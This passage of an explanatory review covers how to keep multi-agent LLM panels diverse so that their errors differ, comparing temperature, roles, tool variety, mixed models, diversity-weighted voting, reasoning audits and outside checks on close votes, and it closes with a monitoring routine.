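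Multiagent fine-tuning has no archive to evaluate, but it requires training six copies of a model instead of one. Subramaniam and colleagues used four high-end GPUs for the open models, and answering the test questions took 12 to 24 hours.

Another drawback of grids is that someone has to choose the features. Three features with ten intervals each give 1,000 cells, and six give a million, far more than a search with a few thousand evaluations can fill. A poor feature can also reward useless variation. If program length is a feature, adding code that never runs can move a program into an empty cell, where it counts as a new type.

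*Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) instead keeps every working program, regardless of its features or score. This avoids having to choose a grid, but the archive can fill with weak or redundant programs, so the rule for choosing parents has to select for the useful ones.

*LEVI* (2026), another evolutionary program search, tested how its starting programs and choice of features affected results on two scheduling problems. Without specially prepared starting programs, the final archives were the most varied, but many of their cells held low-scoring programs. The average cosine distance between programs was 0.090 on one problem and 0.146 on the other. With weaker features, the distances were 0.054 and 0.068. The full method's archives fell between these in variety and had high scores.

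## Keeping prompted agents diverse at run time

Most organisations that use AI agents cannot retrain the models, but they can decide what each agent receives, which models to use, how to combine the answers, and whether to check the result by other means. For tasks that need independent checks, the aim is to have agents make mistakes on different cases, which is harder than getting them to write different text.

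### Higher temperature and new role names

Raising the sampling temperature is the easiest way to vary prompted agents, but it usually does little. In *More Is Not More* (2026), a study of simulated opinions, raising it from 0.7 to 1.0 increased the mean pairwise distance by only 0.001 to 0.004 in five models. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted 990 ideas into 22 categories at a temperature of 1.0 and 23 at 1.5, while at 2.0 the text was often incoherent. According to the same paper, GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer reasoning model, has no temperature setting.

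The effect was larger in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), where raising GPT-4o's temperature from 0 to 1.0 lowered the average similarity of its product ideas from 0.382 to 0.321. A developer who already samples at 1.0 has nothing more to gain from this change. Random personas made the ideas slightly more similar.

How a group of agents works together can affect the diversity of its ideas more than temperature does. Chen and colleagues found that three agents discussing research proposals as equals produced more varied ideas than a group with a leader did, whether the temperature was 0.3, 0.7 or 1.0.

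*Disentangling Topology and Diversity in Multi-Agent LLMs for Multilingual Low-Resource Emotion Detection* (Shernazarov, Basnayake and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving agents different roles improves a vote. Three agents read a short text in one of nine languages and decided by majority vote whether it expressed each of six emotions. In one version, the agents shared a prompt and differed only through random sampling. In another, one agent focused on surface cues, one on context and one on the text's structure. Other versions used fine-tuned models. The table gives F1 scores at a temperature of 0.7. F1 combines missed emotions and false alarms into one number, shown here out of 100.

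| Three agents | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt | 40.7 | 44.6 |
| Different roles | 40.7 | 45.1 |
| One fine-tuned model, sampled three times | 50.0 | 49.1 |
| Three separately fine-tuned versions | 51.6 | 49.8 |

Roles added almost nothing, while fine-tuning added a lot. Most of the gain from fine-tuning came from the training itself, and making the three versions different contributed only 1.5 points for Qwen and 0.8 for Llama. Lowering their temperature to 0.3 added another 1.3 points for Qwen and 3.1 for Llama, so more randomness made the group worse on this task.

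Giving an agent a role cannot add knowledge that the model lacks. The Qwen agents reported no emotion about 97% of the time on texts in Emakhuwa, a language spoken in Mozambique, whether or not they had roles.

Shernazarov and colleagues argue that the roles produced useful differences that the vote failed to use. Their evidence is that a rule favouring the most confident answer raised the Qwen group's score to 45.1. But the same rule raised the group without roles to 44.4, so most of the improvement came from the rule.

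### Different tools and methods

Agents that use different methods are more likely to make different mistakes. For example, an agent that calculates a total with code is unlikely to repeat an arithmetic error that another agent makes when working in prose.

In *TUMIX*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025; a different team from the one that studied research proposals) built a group of fifteen agents on a single model. Some agents reason only in text, while others write and run code, search the web, or do both. After the first round, each agent reads everyone's answers before answering again, and a majority vote decides the final answer. The researchers compared this group with groups that repeated fewer kinds of agent, at nearly the same cost. In the group that repeated a single agent, that agent had access to both code and search, so the comparison tests variety rather than access to tools.

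The table shows accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, and on 198 expert-written science questions from GPQA.

| Kinds of agent | HLE, Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | HLE, Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.0% | 86.1% | 18.2% | 65.8% |
| 3 | 30.2% | 86.6% | 18.6% | 67.1% |
| 15 | 32.3% | 87.9% | 21.2% | 77.3% |

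Using fifteen kinds of agent gave the highest accuracy in every column. The largest gain was 11.5 points, or about 23 questions. On GPQA with the stronger model, where using one kind of agent already gave 86% accuracy, the gain was only 1.8 points, or three or four questions. In a separate test that added agents one at a time, accuracy did not rise noticeably after about twelve agents.

These results favour giving agents different methods rather than different role names, although the two studies used different tasks and models. They do not show whether it helps to give each agent different evidence, because the agents with search could all look up the same web pages. A company could try this by giving one contract reviewer the contract alone, another the previous draft as well, and a third the correspondence. A misleading letter would mislead only one of them, but no reviewer would notice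 a contradiction between the letter and the previous draft.

### When a weaker model improves a vote

A different model may make different mistakes, but it may also make more of them. Whether it improves a majority vote depends on how often it is right when the other members disagree.

Suppose reviewers A and B each judge 100 contracts as sound or faulty, and each is right on 80. A company can add either C, which is also right on 80, or D, which is right on only 70.

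| A and B | Contracts | C is right on | D is right on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 68 | 49 |
| Disagree | 20 | 11 | 14 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| All contracts | 100 | 80 | 70 |

When A and B agree, they decide the panel's verdict. The panel is therefore right on the 70 contracts that both get right, plus those that the third reviewer gets right among the 20 on which they disagree. The total is 81 with C and 84 with D. C's errors have an average correlation of 0.59 with those of A and B, while D's are uncorrelated with theirs.

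D is the better choice if it is right on more than 11 of the 20 disputed contracts. A reviewer that was right half the time on every kind of contract would settle 10 of them correctly, and the panel would do no better than A alone. If A and B were copies that never disagreed, a third reviewer could not change any of the panel's decisions.

The vote also discards correct answers from D, which is right on seven contracts that A and B both get wrong but is outvoted on all seven.

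### Mixed teams against repeated samples of the best model

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) describes a method in which several models, called proposers, answer a request, and another model, the aggregator, reads their answers and writes a new one instead of taking a vote. The process can have several layers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4-based judge compares answers with GPT-4's own, a three-layer mixture of open models scored 65.1% and beat GPT-4o.

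Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested whether this success came from using different models. They replaced the six proposers with six samples from the strongest one and kept the same aggregator. With two layers, the repeated model scored 65.7% and the mixture 59.1%. The original three-layer mixture came close to the repeated model's score but needed more calls.

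The mixture's disadvantage is easy to explain. On their own, the six models scored between 25.4% and 53.1%, with an average of 37.3%, so replacing them with the best one raised the proposers' average quality by almost 16 points. Li and colleagues then tested about 70 combinations of models and temperatures on each of three sets of questions and fitted the formula

performance = a × quality + b × diversity + constant,

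where quality is the proposers' average accuracy and diversity is the Vendi Score of their answers, both measured in standard deviations. The weight on quality was 2.6, 4.5 and 4.7 points on the three sets, and the weight on diversity was 1.8, 1.4 and 2.8. Both helped, but quality mattered more, although a diversity score based on texts may undervalue a model whose errors are independent.

Li and colleagues got mixed results when they tested evenly matched models. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B were each right about 66% of the time. With Qwen as the aggregator, accuracy was 69.0% with six Qwen samples, 70.7% with three samples from each model, and 71.3% with six Llama samples. In a version that combined answers in sequence, adding Llama after 30 Qwen samples raised accuracy by about 2 points, while adding a model 5 points weaker than Qwen lowered it by more than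 1.5. Li and colleagues present the 2-point gain as a benefit of mixing models. It could also mean that Llama's answers were more useful to this aggregator, since six Llama samples had done better than the mixture.

Other studies favour variety. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that mixed teams beat larger uniform ones for the same number of calls. *TUMIX* also tested an adapted version of the repeated-sampling method, which repeated the best of its fifteen agents. This scored 29.3% on HLE, compared with 32.3% for the varied group. The paper notes that this disagrees with Li and colleagues' conclusion.

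Differences in quality can explain much of the conflict. The fifteen agents had similar first-round accuracy on HLE, from 18.4% to 23.0%, so the varied group gave up little quality. In the AlpacaEval mixture, the best model scored more than twice as high as the worst.

The value of mixing models also depends on whether anyone knows which model is best for a given question. Li and colleagues pooled general-knowledge, coding and mathematics questions, with a specialist model for each kind. The best mixture scored 60.0%, barely above the 59.7% for repeated samples of the best all-round model. Sampling the right specialist six times for each question scored 62.7%. A mixed team is therefore most useful when its members have different strengths but similar overall accuracy, and nobody can tell in advance which one is best for a question.

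### Weighting votes by diversity

If several agents reason in nearly the same way, a voting rule could count them for less. Patel (2026), in *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees*, tested such a rule with three copies of Qwen2.5 14B, which had the roles of methodical solver, sceptical verifier and concise expert. It works as follows:

1. Each agent writes a short piece of reasoning, and software converts it into an embedding.
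2. The software gives each agent a weight proportional to 1 minus its average similarity to the other agents.
3. Each agent reads the beginning of the others' reasoning and gives a final answer.
4. The answer with the greatest total weight wins.

On 100 school mathematics questions, the average similarity between the agents' reasoning was 0.888. Patel also calculates an effective rank of 2.17 out of a possible 3 and concludes that the committee had the diversity of roughly two independent agents. That conclusion depends on the formula, because effective rank is calculated like the Vendi Score but uses the square roots of the eigenvalues, which gives more weight to minor differences. Three texts with a pairwise similarity of 0.888 have an effective rank of about 2.2 and a Vendi Score of about 1.4.

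In the main test, the weighted vote answered 87% of the questions correctly, compared with 84% for a plain vote among five samples of the model and 82% for a single answer. The weighted vote used 26% fewer tokens than the five samples, partly because it generated three short pieces of reasoning and three full answers instead of five full answers. It still used almost four times as many tokens as a single answer.

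The accuracy gain did not replicate. When Patel repeated the test, the weighted vote and the plain vote both scored 85%. On 50 questions with a different embedding model, the weighted vote scored 80% and the plain vote 86%.

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that the weights caused the gain. Let d₁₂ be the distance between agents 1 and 2, which is 1 minus their similarity, and so on. Leaving out a common factor, the weights are

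w₁ = d₁₂ + d₁₃, w₂ = d₁₂ + d₂₃, w₃ = d₁₃ + d₂₃.

If agents 2 and 3 agree against agent 1, their combined weight is w₁ + 2d₂₃, which is at least w₁, so a lone agent can never outvote the other two, however unusual its reasoning. With three agents, the weights can decide the result only when all three give different answers.

The rule has more influence in larger groups. Suppose three of five agents reason identically, while the other two are equally distant from every other agent. Each of the three then gets half the weight of each of the other two, so if the two agree, they outvote the three by 2 to 1.5. Whether this improves accuracy depends on why their reasoning is unusual, since an agent may also reason differently because it is confused.

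### Auditing the reasoning

The other contract reviewers outvoted D on the seven contracts where only D was right. Reading the agents' reasoning could recover the right answer in such cases. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this, AgentAuditor, in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*.

Software splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps with similar embeddings, forming a tree in which agents share a path until they disagree. At each fork, a language model acting as auditor reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, then follows the better-supported branch to the next fork or to an answer. The researchers trained the auditor on examples where the more popular branch was sometimes wrong, so that it would not simply follow the majority.

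In one example, several agents planned a pizza order. The auditor rejected one branch that confused quantities for pizzas of different sizes and another that added a person, Kate, who was not in the question. The remaining branch, which only a minority had followed, was correct.

The method was about 3.2 points more accurate than a majority vote across four ways of organising agents and four sets of questions. The table divides the questions by whether the majority was right. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and AMC contains competition problems.

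| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, only a minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, only a minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Model that judges the full reasoning | 90% | 7% | 83% | 73% |
| AgentAuditor | 97% | 65% | 92% | 82% |

Auditing sometimes overturns a correct majority. On GSM8K, it increases overall accuracy if there is at least one question that only a minority gets right for every 24 that the majority gets right. On AMC, where auditing overturned correct majorities more often, the ratio must be at least about one to ten.

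The audit used 973 tokens per question, compared with 1,762 for a model that judged the full reasoning. A majority vote needs no extra tokens. The benefit on GSM8K was 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.4 to 0.7 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Qwen agents' majority vote was already right more than 92% of the time, so stronger current models may also gain little on questions this easy.

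Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot help if no agent has found the right answer. The auditor is also a language model, so it may accept a false premise that it shares with the agents.

### Outside checks and close votes

A check that does not use a language model avoids that risk. A set of tests can check a program, for example, and ordinary software can check that the payments in a contract add up to the stated total.

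Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, studied the effect of giving such a check one vote on a panel. Seven language models judged 3,241 programs as correct or incorrect without running them. Shu then replaced one model's vote with the result of running a fifth of each program's tests. The full set of tests determined whether each program was actually correct.

Replacing one vote out of seven can change the outcome only if the vote was 4 to 3. In a 5 to 2 vote, the majority still has at least four votes whatever the check finds. For the same reason, D was useful only on the contracts where A and B disagreed.

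The panel's votes split 4 to 3 on 16.2% of the programs. When Shu replaced a randomly chosen judge, accuracy on those programs rose by 11.2 percentage points. Replacing one judge could not change the majority verdict on the other programs, so overall accuracy rose by only 1.8 points, from 82.4% to 84.3%. Tests on harder programming problems and with nine judges showed the same pattern.

The effective number of judges did not reflect this benefit. It fell from 2.61 to 2.57, a change that could easily be due to chance. The seven judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.28 with one another, and the tests' errors had a correlation of 0.31 with the judges'. Replacing one judge affects only 6 of the 21 pairs, so the average correlation and the effective number barely change. The correlation also covers every program, including the large majority on which the replacement could not matter.

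The tests helped because they were more accurate than the panel on close votes (81.7% compared with 62.1%). Shu found no evidence that they helped because their errors were unusually independent. Simulated checks with the same overall accuracy but randomly placed errors would have gained more, 14.6 points on average.

Shu also tried always replacing a judge from the majority, which in effect lets the tests decide every 4 to 3 vote. This raised overall accuracy to 85.6%. But the tests alone were right 87.6% of the time, and the best single judge 87.2%, so accuracy was not a reason to keep the panel.

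Consulting an outside check only when the vote is close makes sense if the check is slow and counts as one vote. Here the tests took 49 milliseconds, compared with almost 6 seconds for one judge, and they did not need to be limited to one vote. A program that failed any test was incorrect by definition, so a failure could safely have overruled even a unanimous panel. Of the panel's 569 errors, 370 came on votes that were not close, and one extra vote could not have corrected any of them.

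The tests had an unusual advantage because they were part of the standard for judging which programs were correct. A check on contracts would probably produce both false positives and false negatives, and a company would need to know how often each occurs before letting the check override the reviewers.

### A monitoring routine

No study has tested a complete routine for monitoring diversity in a working system, but there is evidence for several of its parts.

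Software should save each agent's first answer before the agent sees any others. On HLE, at least one of the fifteen *TUMIX* agents was right on 51.9% of questions in the first round but only 33.9% in the sixth. Meanwhile, their average accuracy rose from 21.1% to 32.4%, so discussion helped the typical agent but eliminated many correct answers. A company can use the saved answers to find those losses and measure how similar the agents were before they influenced one another.

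The company should also regularly give the agents cases with known answers, mixed in with ordinary work. It can then record each agent's accuracy, the correlation between their errors, and how often all the agents fail on the same case. Rare joint failures take many cases to detect. If there are none in 300 cases, the company can be only about 95% confident that the joint failure rate is no higher than 1%.

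A company should separate results by the size of the majority, as Shu recommends. An outside check should cover close votes and a random sample of unanimous ones, because the company is least likely to notice unanimous errors.

Embeddings can give an early warning of low diversity when there are no known answers. Patel suggests measuring how similar the agents' reasoning is in a small trial before paying for a larger committee, and first confirming that agents whose reasoning is further apart in the embeddings also disagree more about the answer.

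The company should rerun the known cases whenever a model, prompt or tool changes, and also on a schedule, since a provider can change a model without changing its name. Each case needs several runs, because a small change after an update may be chance. Shu asked judges for the same verdict five times at a temperature of 0, and at least one result differed for 3 of the 15 sampled combinations of judge and program.

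| Step | What researchers have tested | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Save first answers | Discussion can eliminate correct answers | Whether reviewing saved answers prevents failures |
| Track errors on known cases | Shared errors are measurable on benchmarks | How well the results predict failures in daily work |
| Separate results by majority | An outside vote helps only when the vote is close | The best share of unanimous verdicts to check |
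| Measure similarity of reasoning | Similarity stayed stable when Patel repeated the test | Whether it predicts shared errors in a committee |
| Recheck after updates | Verdicts can vary without an update | How often updates make agents' errors more alike |
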